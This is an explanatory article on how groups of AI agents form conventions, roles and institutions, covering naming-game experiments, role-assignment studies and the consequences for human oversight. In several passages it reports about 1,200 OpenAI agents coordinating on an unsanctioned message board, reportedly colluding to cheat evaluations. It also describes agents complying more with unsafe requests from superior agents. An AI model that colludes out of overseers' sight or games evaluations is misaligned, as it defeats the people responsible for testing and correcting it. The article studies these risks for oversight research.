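# Unions, councils and job titles among AI agents: how groups of agents organise themselves, and what that means for human oversight

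## What it means for AI agents to organise themselves

Self-organisation among AI agents occurs when a group of AI systems that can read and answer one another develops shared rules, a division of labour or positions of authority that no person set up. Researchers have looked for it in laboratory games, simulated towns and teams of agents at work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents under test at OpenAI pooled their efforts on an unsanctioned message board, although the company had meant to keep them apart.

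Interest in how artificial agents organise themselves predates language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces it to simulations such as Robert Axelrod's in 1986, in which self-interested programs developed cooperation and norms, and Luc Steels's in 1995, in which programs developed a shared vocabulary through repeated interactions in pairs, without central control. Those programs followed hand-written rules and traded abstract symbols. Today's agents write in ordinary language, and what their models learned from human text influences every exchange. Their exchanges are therefore much easier to read but much harder to explain.

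### Agents and the channels between them

A large language model by itself is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in further code, called a harness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness builds the model's prompt, passes the output to tools such as a browser or a command line, feeds the result back and repeats. This lets the agent work on a task for many steps without a person approving each one. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it is supposed to act for.

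Agents share a channel as soon as one's output can reach another's prompt. The harness may deliver the output as a message, or one agent may open a file that another wrote in a shared folder. The group may also have a common memory, from which the harness fetches relevant passages at each step. In each case, text from elsewhere becomes part of the model's input and affects what it writes next. Such a channel can exist without anyone building it on purpose, wherever one agent can leave a trace that another can look up. The July board, for example, was the cache of a server for software packages.

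What an agent writes there can outlast the agent. A model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless something puts it back into the prompt. Anthropic described each new session of a long task as starting "with no memory of what came before", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, so its engineers had the agent leave artifacts for the next session. The company's *Memory tool* documentation describes files that persist between sessions and that its model Claude can create, read, update and delete. The same is true in groups. Agents on the July board came and went as their runs began and ended, as SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* recounts, and the board's creator handed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing budget, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace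 investigation* (2026).

### Convention, role and institution

Organisation comes in different strengths, and an ordinary office kitchen is enough to tell them apart.

When people who share a kitchen put clean mugs to the left of the sink and dirty ones to the right, they are following a convention. The reverse would work just as well, but each person follows the arrangement because the others do, and would switch if they did. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defines a convention as the outcome that everyone expects where two or more equivalent actions are possible, though it notes that other researchers don't require the actions to be equivalent.

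Suppose that Rosa starts buying the coffee. After a few months her colleagues bring her their money, complain to her when the tin is empty and accept her choice of beans. She now has a role, meaning a set of tasks and powers that the others expect one member of the group to have, even though nobody has given her a title. If a colleague put a "Head of Coffee" sign on his door but nobody brought him coffee money, he would have only the title. The difference matters for agents because a prompt can easily give an agent a title, whether or not other agents treat it as having the role.

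*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a study of teams of agents, uses "role" in a narrower sense, to mean a function that the context of a task activates in a model. It argues that an agent can switch freely from architect to analyst, so fixed roles only copy a human limitation. That may be right about the agent that switches, but the other agents still need to know which one to ask.

Suppose Rosa, who collects the coffee money, leaves the firm. If the coffee runs out for good, her role ended when she left. If somebody else takes over the tin, newcomers pay in because that is how the kitchen works, and the regulars speak to anyone who drinks without paying, the kitchen has an institution. Its rules persist when members change, and members expect one another to follow them. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a simulation, loosely based on Thomas Hobbes's ideas, whose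 agents began in anarchy, agreed on social contracts and delegated the power to enforce them. Delegated enforcement goes well beyond a convention, but to be an institution in the full sense, the arrangement would also have to hold for agents that had no part in making it. Where runs last only hours or days, new agents constantly take over from old ones, and rules usually pass between them in writing.

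All these definitions depend on what agents expect, which nobody can read directly from behaviour. Ten agents that all do the same thing may just have the same habit from the same training. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) objects that much research on groups of language models takes converging behaviour as proof of a norm. It privately asks each agent, in every round, about its empirical expectations (what the others will do) and its normative ones (what the others think one ought to do), and uses the answers as measurements without treating them as human-like mental states. The same distinction separates the mugs from the coffee money in the kitchen, where putting a mug on the wrong side is a mistake but never paying wrongs the others.

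### Assigned, emergent and mixed organisation

Organisation among AI agents is assigned when people write roles and rules into the agents' instructions or software, for example in a prompt that makes one agent the manager and another the tester. Emergent organisation arises from the agents' own exchanges, without anyone having specified it. Flint Ashery and colleagues define emergence strictly, requiring that purely local interactions lead to coordination across the whole population without a central institution intervening. An experiment fails this standard if it rewards agents for reaching agreement across the group or tells each of them what the whole group is doing, because it then cannot show that local incentives would have been enough. They concede that researchers in their field commonly use the term "emergence" for those cases too.

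Most of the interesting cases lie between assigned and emergent organisation. Suppose the designers of a simulated town supply a town hall with a noticeboard and a means of voting, but give no instructions for its use. The agents might meet there weekly and elect a chair, or they might use it for storage or not at all. In the first case, the hall is assigned and the chair is emergent, but the meetings are partly both, because supplying a hall with a means of voting is a fairly strong hint to meet.

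Published results can also be hard to classify as assigned or emergent organisation. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* lists a Valentine's Day party, organised by agents in a simulated town of 25, as an emergent social behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues add that the plan for the party came from a user's prompt, and the agents passed on the invitations and turned up. In AgentVerse, the designers fixed four stages of work, from recruiting experts to evaluating the result, but the agents also volunteered help and criticised deviating peers to bring them into line, which nobody had programmed them to do. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that assigned and emergent organisation are ends of a spectrum, which seems the only workable view.

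The amount of structure that people supply also affects how well a group performs. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, teams scored 0.503 for quality under a protocol with near-total autonomy and 0.724, in a pilot, under one with bounded autonomy. So when a self-organised group does well, some of the credit may belong to whoever set the limits on its autonomy.

### Three explanations of organised behaviour

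If agents appoint a coordinator without being told to, there are three rival explanations, and each requires different evidence.

One is imitation. Human writing is full of committees, managers and minutes, and a model trained on it may reproduce the pattern in similar settings. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that emergence is hard to distinguish from retrieval. For example, when simulated settlers in the game Minecraft become farmers, miners and guards, they are taking on roles that are common in the training text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make a similar criticism of experiments with the naming game, in which pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same name. Given a description of the set-up, most of the 14 models they tested recognised a coordination game and identified the best move after a success, though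 they were worse at predicting the outcome for the whole group. An observer therefore cannot tell whether agents are working out a convention or repeating one from their training data. To separate the two, Barrie and Törnberg would want a game with no precedent in the literature, or strict control over the training data. They doubt that relabelling a familiar game would stop models from recognising it.

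Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that a small committed minority could overturn an established name in their experiments, even though the textbook strategy is to keep the winning name. This is good evidence that the models were not repeating a memorised outcome. It is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because the reversals reportedly match experiments with people, and a model may have learned from text how people give way to a stubborn few. Organisation that serves no purpose, such as a treasurer in a world without money, would be stronger evidence of imitation, as would organisation that disappears in a truly unfamiliar setting.

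Agents may also cooperate because they were trained or instructed to. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by rewarding certain behaviour, which can include cooperation with other agents. Wijk and colleagues mention a researcher's remark that the agents on the July board had received such training for certain cases, but this was outside the scope of their investigation. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training which rewards the group's result could teach an agent to give up its own. This hypothesis supposes that OpenAI had trained the model in this way, and nothing in the post confirms it. A good test would compare two versions of one model, with and without the cooperative training, in the same situation, but hardly anyone outside the laboratories can run it. It is easier to find out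 whether the agents were instructed to cooperate, since someone with access can read the prompts.

The remaining account attributes organisation to the incentives of the situation. An essay on the July events in the online magazine Social Europe argues that the agents were trying to complete tasks and explored the gap between what the designers intended and what the environment rewarded, which required no hostile intentions. If this is right, agents should organise only when the incentives favour it. The coordinator should disappear if each agent can finish its task alone or if sending messages is penalised, and models from different developers should organise in similar ways when they face the same situation. An agent that gives up its own score to help the others would be evidence against this account, unless it had nothing left to lose.

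All three explanations can be true of one case. An agent may get the idea of a coordinator from text, an inclination to help from training, and a reason to coordinate from duplicated work. A transcript, the record of one agent's run, will rarely show which explanations apply, because an agent could write "we need someone to assign tasks" under any of them. To find out, researchers need to remove one of these factors and run the group again.

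### What a group adds to its members

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe capabilities and goals that belong to a group but to none of its members, such as a termite colony's ability to build a mound. They ascribe a goal to a group only where doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so the idea requires no group mind. In one of their illustrations, three narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals are joined into a workflow that could design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of each system alone. In early 2025 they called such discussion quite speculative and knew of no example among advanced agents. The July board is now at least a candidate, because Wijk and colleagues judge that its agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably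 not have reached alone.

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, cascading failures and information leaks among the dynamics that such tests cannot predict. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), norms that emerge without oversight can also entrench an early accident, shut out agents that do not conform and create hierarchies that are hard to see from outside, which matters most where the norms decide who gets access to shared resources.

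### Four questions for any case

Cases as different as a naming game and a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files can be compared by asking four questions: what people had arranged, what the agents added, whether the arrangement bound anyone, and what overseers could see.

Observers can tell how much the agents contributed only by subtracting what people had arranged, and the Valentine's party shows how easily they skip that step. A rule binds an agent if the agent follows it even when its own task would go better without it, or if the agent is penalised for breaking it. Agents that talk about a union have formed one only once a member gives something up because the others decided on it.

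Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it, and stop or correct it. The Social Europe essay describes control in nearly the same terms and adds that a kill switch does not amount to control. Informal norms among agents can be visible to people because agents write in ordinary language, and van Duijn and colleagues count it as an advantage of these simulations that researchers can read the exchanges. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for institutions in societies of agents, is therefore too general in claiming that such norms remain invisible to human oversight until they take institutional form. But there can be too much for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had so much material from the July board that they left most of the analysis to other AI agents, and they expect that they missed some of those agents' errors.

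Even a complete view of events would not settle who is accountable for them. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a harm and bear its consequences. As the Social Europe essay observes, the law looks for an actor, an action and a harm that follows from it. When hundreds of agents each contribute a small step, perhaps for different principals, the link between actor and harm is hard to trace, and every principal can point out that its own agent did very little.

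## How agents settle on a shared convention: the naming experiments

A shared name is about the simplest convention a group can have, and most of the controlled evidence on conventions among AI agents comes from the naming game. In this game, a computer picks two members of a group at random. Each chooses a name without seeing the other's choice, and both gain if the names match. Then another pair plays. Researchers first ran the game with simple programs and with people. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) later ran it with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

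The standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten letters to choose from. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Before each choice, the prompt listed the agent's last five rounds, with both players' letters and the score. The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and didn't mention a group. The letters came in a new random order every time, so agents couldn't agree just by taking the first one on the list.

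The experiment used Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, whole groups came to use a single letter. This took at most 15 population rounds (a unit of time that scales with the size of the group), except with Llama-2, the oldest model, which took longer. Llama-3 groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

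The experimenters rewarded agents for matching, so the result can't show that agents would look for a common name without a reason to. But they rewarded only pairs, and it isn't obvious that agreement in pairs should spread. Barrie and Törnberg had objected that it was trivial for an agent to repeat a name that had just worked. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that this habit can hinder agreement across the group, because different pairs may settle on different names. They also asked the models whom they thought they were playing, and every answer described a single opponent, which suggests that the models weren't following a script for uniting a population.

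### Four agents and two names

In this example, four agents choose between two names, Q and M, and play in two pairs each round. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often a Llama-3.1 agent picks each name after the most likely histories of one or two rounds, so rounds 2 and 3 below use the model's most frequent choices.

| Round | Pairs | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
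| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | Q | M | M | M |
| 2 | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | M | Q | M | M |
| 3 | 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | M | M | M | Q |
| 4 | any | M | M | M | M |

In round 1 the agents have no history, so their choices are close to coin tosses, and three of the four happen to play M. After a match, the model repeats the name it just played about 99% of the time. After a mismatch, it switches to its partner's name at least 95% of the time. Agents 1 and 2, who mismatched, therefore swap names in round 2, and M still leads by three to one. If agents remembered only one round and always followed this rule, the lead would never grow, because each mismatch would only move the single Q to another agent.

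A longer memory breaks the deadlock. Agent 2 earlier played M and saw Q, and in round 2 it plays Q and sees M. It then returns to M 85% of the time. Agent 4 has just had its first mismatch and switches to Q 84% of the time. But in round 3 agent 4 meets agent 1 and sees M again, and by now every agent has seen M from at least two of its three partners. The measurements stop at this point, but if each agent now plays the name that most of its partners have used, all four play M. Every pair then matches from that round on, and no agent has a reason to change.

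### A bias that appears only in the group

Q and M are equally good names, but a three-to-one lead is less secure for Q than for M. If the same four agents start with three Qs and one M and meet in the same pairs, the measured probabilities imply that Q will lose its lead by round 3 about half the time, compared with only about 13% of the time for M when it starts with the same lead.

Testing a single new agent would miss this, because a Llama-3.1 agent with no history picks M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Agents treat M and Q differently once they have a history. After two mismatches in a row, an agent that started with M returns to it 85% of the time, while an agent that started with Q returns to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this add up over many rounds, and all 40 Llama-3.1 groups settled on M.

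The table gives Flint Ashery and colleagues' figures for all four models when Q and M were the only names. The last two columns cover committed agents, which always play the rival name.

| Model | Single new agent picks M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
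| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama-3 gave the most striking result, since single agents leaned very slightly towards Q but every group settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The choice of names also matters. When Llama-3 groups chose between F and J, F won only 24 times out of 40. The bias persisted with reworded prompts and with random strings in place of letters. It also appeared in a version of Llama-3.1 without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

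In a university press statement by Quadir, Ashery says of the agents that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone". That seems a little too strong. The percentages in the worked example describe single agents with given histories, so a developer could in principle find the bias without running a group. But the developer would have to know which histories to test, and a test that starts every agent with an empty memory doesn't include any of them.

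### How many committed agents overturn a convention

To find the tipping point, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only matches on one name, then introduced the committed agents. When an ordinary agent meets a committed one, it records a mismatch and the rival name. If there are only a few committed agents, later matches push those records out of its memory. Above a critical number, ordinary agents begin to encounter the rival name from one another, and the old convention collapses.

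This is good evidence that the shared name is a true convention, since agents drop it once enough of the others do. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a name varies widely. Llama-3.1 groups abandoned Q for M with no committed agents at all, whereas overturning M in a Llama-2 group took two thirds of the agents. Claude's 21% is close to the 25% that an earlier experiment found in people. Llama-3's 2% deserves some caution, because those agents remembered three rounds instead of five and the researchers ran each test only three times.

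The share of committed agents needed to change a convention also depends on which word is in use and which would replace it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with four openly available models and several sets of words. In groups running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a committed 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A convention that has survived one alternative may therefore give way easily to another, so nobody can give a single safe figure for a group.

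### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a preprint by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), reported an experiment in which agents agreed without any reward. The ten models tested, from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, date from 2023 and 2024. Science Advances later published the work as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, and soon afterwards, in August 2026, the news site ScienceAlert described it in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026).

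Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, such as "k" or "z", and the group is evenly split. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all its "friends" with their current options, and prompts it to say which option it wants to support. The agent has no memory and gains nothing by agreeing. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

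De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly a model follows the majority. Let $m$ be the lead of one option, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. The probability that an agent picks that option is then roughly

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

where $\beta$ is the "majority force" of the model. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent tosses a coin. Suppose that 60% of the group supports k, so that $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta$ at 1, the next agent picks k about 60% of the time, which only reproduces the existing split. With $\beta$ at 3 it picks k 77% of the time, and the lead grows. A lasting majority therefore needs a $\beta$ above 1.

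Full agreement is harder, since a few agents may keep straying. In a group that already agrees, the formula gives each agent a chance of about $e^{-2\beta}$ of picking the other option. Agreement is easy to reach only if the expected number of stray agents in a group of $N$ is below about one, so $\beta$ must exceed $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. That is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the list of friends gets longer. Beyond a certain size, agreement would take impractically long. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. When they let a divided group of 150 Llama agents split repeatedly by opinion, the fragments eventually became small enough to stay together.

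There is little evidence for the figure of 1,000. The preprint reports only one GPT-4 Turbo run at that size. Its claim that the limit is even higher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an inference from the majority force measured in groups of up to 1,000.

Researchers disagree about why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a re-analysis, attributes it to models failing to notice narrow majorities in long lists, though they recognise large majorities at any group size. De Marzo and colleagues had tested something similar by asking models for the most common letter in nearly balanced sequences. Accuracy hardly fell with length, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still got 80% right with 501 letters, although it could not reach agreement with 50 other agents. So the models can usually identify a narrow majority when asked to, but they may still miss it when asked which option they want to support.

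The agreement among the 1,000 agents doesn't meet Flint Ashery and colleagues' strict definition of emergence, because every agent could see the state of the whole group. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' own experiment, agents saw only their own rounds but earned points for matching. Neither experiment shows agents reaching agreement when they have no reward for matching and no view of the whole group. De Marzo told Öz that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that the results don't show agents working together on complex tasks.

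### Newer models, and rules that cost something

The original naming game used models that are now more than two years old. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a version with 24 agents and ten names on twelve openly available models, several of them newer. Agents formed a convention with ten of the twelve models. The study also tested how many agents had to be committed to a different name before the group switched to it. This tipping point could be estimated for seven models, and it was 20% of the agents for two of them and 30% or more for the other five. With two further models, the convention survived even when 40% of the agents were committed to a different name.

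Five of these groups agreed suspiciously fast, matching on the first name in the list in each of their first 20 interactions. Bin Tareaf had shown every agent the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, the five groups took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, but still settled on the same name as before. Their agents evidently shared a preference for that name from the start, so they had much less to settle than the four agents in the worked example.

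Details unrelated to the game could also decide the outcome. One model stopped forming conventions when its character description was given as a table instead of a sentence. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) also finds large differences between models, with most open-source ones reaching consensus less often than people do. Bin Tareaf's models were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card and don't represent the strongest current systems. Much more capable agents did develop conventions on the July board, but that was not a controlled experiment.

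A shared name is also very different from an institution. An agent gives up nothing by using the winning letter, so the naming game doesn't show whether agents would keep a rule that went against their own interest. Bin Tareaf tested a case closer to this, in which four agents could each keep their points or put some into a common pool that benefited all of them. In one version, they could also give up points to take points away from others. In a well-known experiment with people, being able to punish others this way raised contributions. Among the agents, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison and had no clear effect in the rest. Contributions fell furthest in the models that used the most points on punishment.

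## Job titles in teams of working agents: assigned against self-chosen roles

Agents in the naming games all had the same job. When agents do real work, developers often divide it by giving each agent a job title, such as manager, engineer or reviewer, in its instructions. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MetaGPT, a software-writing framework whose agents are architects, coders and testers.

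A job title's effect depends on what the developer attaches to it. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, describe software that builds each agent's prompt in four layers: a character and the limits on its behaviour, the state of the task, the tools available at this stage, and the required form of the answer. A gatekeeper, for example, has to answer "approve" or "reject", and the program uses that word to decide where the work goes next, so the gatekeeper can stop other agents' work. An agent that is merely told "You are a senior reviewer" can do this only if the others happen to listen.

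Job titles alone do have some effect on how agents behave. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) set up conversations between agents with unequal jobs, such as a school principal and a teacher. GPT-5 agents persuaded their partner 18.2% of the time when they held the higher position and 15.7% when they held the lower one. In three small models the gap was about six percentage points. Agents also complied slightly more often with unsafe requests from a superior. Vijjini told Science News (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*) that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation", which again explains organised behaviour as imitation.

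Titles also change what agents do. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role descriptions from teams of agents solving mathematics problems. Every agent in a team gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles and at least 85% without them, mostly because the planner stopped planning and answered too. The new prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer, which must explain part of the increase. The roles did not produce better first answers.

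Even a title with real powers may achieve little. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office, and staff later installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Cash had a tool for setting targets, and Claudius had to report to it. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, and Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its CEO. A third agent, which designed merchandise with its own tools, was more successful. It took over a separate piece of work, whereas Cash was there to review Claudius's decisions.

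### The case for letting agents choose

Victoria Dochkina argues in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that capable agents do better when they choose their own roles. She reports testing eight models and eight coordination protocols on more than 25,000 tasks, in groups of 4 to 256 agents. However, her breakdown of the tasks adds up to only 20,810, which she elsewhere gives as the number of distinct configurations. She gives results for four protocols and leaves the other four, which are inspired by biology, for a later paper. The quality scores below come from a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

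| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it acts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 |

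Suppose four agents use the sequential protocol to plan a company's move to a stricter security system. The first reads the task, decides to be a network architect and writes an inventory of the systems. The second reads the inventory, sees that nobody has dealt with passwords and permissions, and becomes an identity specialist. The third reads both contributions and works out what could go wrong during the move. The fourth reads all three, finds nothing useful to add and abstains.

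Dochkina calls this a hybrid because people fix the order while the agents choose their roles and whether to take part. But people also set the rule that every agent must pick a role or abstain, so it's no surprise that roles and abstentions appear.

Sequential teams beat fully autonomous ones (the "Shared" protocol) by 44% in the pilot. In a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they beat centrally coordinated teams by 14%, scoring 0.875 against 0.767. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the advantage in the same test was about 12%. Self-chosen roles did not always beat assigned ones, since centrally coordinated teams in the pilot outperformed both protocols in which agents chose roles without seeing any finished work.

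Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is the best information an agent can have. Announced intentions may change, old roles may not suit the new task, and a coordinator's plan may be poor. This is plausible, but it weakens the case against assigned roles. Agents under a coordinator cannot choose their roles, but they also work in parallel and so cannot see each other's finished work. A test to separate the two effects would have agents take turns in a fixed order and read all the work so far, but with roles assigned to them.

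A smaller comparison in the same paper tests the roles more directly. Eight Claude agents scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.594, only 3.5% higher, when they organised themselves freely. With GLM-5, free organisation lowered the score from 0.574 to 0.519. Much of the 14% may therefore come from reading colleagues' work rather than from choosing roles.

Dochkina also uses the drop with GLM-5 as the main evidence that self-organisation only suits models above a certain level of ability, and that weaker ones need rigid structure. But GLM-5 is one of the three "strong" models that did better under the sequential protocol than under a coordinator, and the 44% advantage came from GPT-4.1-mini. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that weaker models need more help from the protocol to choose roles well.

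### How good is "quality"?

The tasks were synthetic, and a separate language model rather than a person graded the answers. It gave one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. The 14% advantage amounts to about 1.7 points out of 16. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer wordy answers, which could skew the comparison if agents that build on one another's work write longer ones. She says a check by human graders is a priority.

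Self-organised teams look less effective in tests with known right answers. Pappu and colleagues had four different models discuss a question for four rounds without assigned roles, then take a majority vote. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member. Accurately labelling one member the expert didn't close the gap. The other agents gave the expert's view too little weight, tending to average it with everybody else's, and larger teams did this more. In similar exercises, groups of people who know who the expert is reliably match that person's performance. The agents' averaging also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

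These results don't contradict Dochkina's, since she compared teams only with other teams. A self-organised team may do better than a managed one and still do worse than its best member working alone. Her smallest groups had four agents, so her experiment can't show whether the task needed a team.

### Five thousand names

In Dochkina's paper, groups of eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, which is probably its most quoted number. She concludes that agents reinvent their specialisation for each task. But the figure counts names, and two names can describe the same work. An agent that calls itself an "API security reviewer" on Monday and an "interface risk analyst" on Tuesday adds two to the count, even if it runs through the same checklist both times. With 64 agents the total was 5,010, only four more, which is hard to explain if each agent invents its specialisation independently.

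Dochkina's measure of role stability raises another doubt. In one passage, she cites a rise in the share of unique roles, from 75% with 4 agents to 91% with 64, as evidence that roles are fluid. In another, she reports that an index of role stability rises from 0.750 to 0.906 over the same group sizes, in experiments where the software assigned subtasks by skill. She presents these as opposite regimes and doesn't explain why the numbers match.

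A better test is to observe what agents do. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) did this in 208 runs without assigned roles, classifying 13,786 messages by type of behaviour. Agents working in groups came to behave differently from one another, while agents working in isolation hardly differed. The differences were much greater in groups that mixed models than in groups of copies of the same model. Some agents also compensated when another failed. The agents' names and the wording of the prompt affected the differences too, so they came partly from what people had supplied.

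Differences between agents aren't always useful, however. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on groups of ten agents, whose personas gave them stable habits, such as always guessing low numbers. Performance improved only where the agents both differed from one another and aligned with the group's goal. Counting role names can at best capture the differences, not the alignment.

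*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a clearer case of self-chosen specialisation. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical prompts, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. This looks like a real division of labour, whatever the agents called themselves. In a second experiment, Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of the types of team to form, and gave others a designated CEO. The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, including those made under a CEO, so this is only weak evidence that titles are useless.

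### Abstention and a very flat hierarchy

Dochkina also reports that agents stayed out of tasks when they had little to add. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that didn't contribute had chosen to withdraw, which is 63%, though a chart in the paper gives 38%. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. Dochkina treats this as a sign that Claude can judge its own competence, but also writes that weaker models abstain too much, which the GLM-5 figure doesn't support. In groups of 256, about 45% of the agents sat idle, and quality was no better than with 64 agents, at 4.6 times the cost.

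Dochkina measures "spontaneous hierarchy" as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another in a single run. This averaged 1.22 on the simplest tasks and 1.56 on the hardest, and it reached 2.0 as groups grew to 64 agents. She interprets that as at most two layers of management. But an agent can depend on another's work without taking orders from it, so these chains don't show that any agent managed another.

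The paper also does not report any agent keeping a leading position from one task to the next, which would be unlikely for agents that pick a new role each time. The roles of Dochkina's agents are therefore closer to labels on single pieces of work than to the role Rosa had in the office kitchen, and nothing in the results amounts to an institution.

### Seven governments in software

People can also assign a whole form of organisation to a team of agents. Fei and colleagues modelled teams of agents on seven historical governments and compared them with a single agent. Every agent had an assigned role, so the institutions did not evolve among the agents themselves, despite the paper's title. The table gives success rates in per cent on 23 tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars.

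| Model for the team | How the work moves | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single agent) | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain, with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Chain | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Longer chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | Reviewer can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
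| United States | Five reviews; a rejection ends the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Four units work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven agents vote on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

For each model, the best and worst arrangements are at least 57 points apart, but each model did best under a different one. Under the Tang design, titles and powers were the same for MiniMax and Kimi. With MiniMax, sending plans back for revision worked well, and no task scored zero. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval. With Kimi and Gemini, the single agent did better than five of the seven governments.

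Fei and colleagues then tried 104 longer tasks, and the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank to 8 to 12 points. Simple chains without reviewers did best with all three models. Fei and colleagues suggest that when a task is hard enough, the model's ability to plan matters more than how the agents are arranged. A review of the field, *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), similarly finds that teams tend to help when work splits into independent parts and can do harm when each step depends closely on the last.

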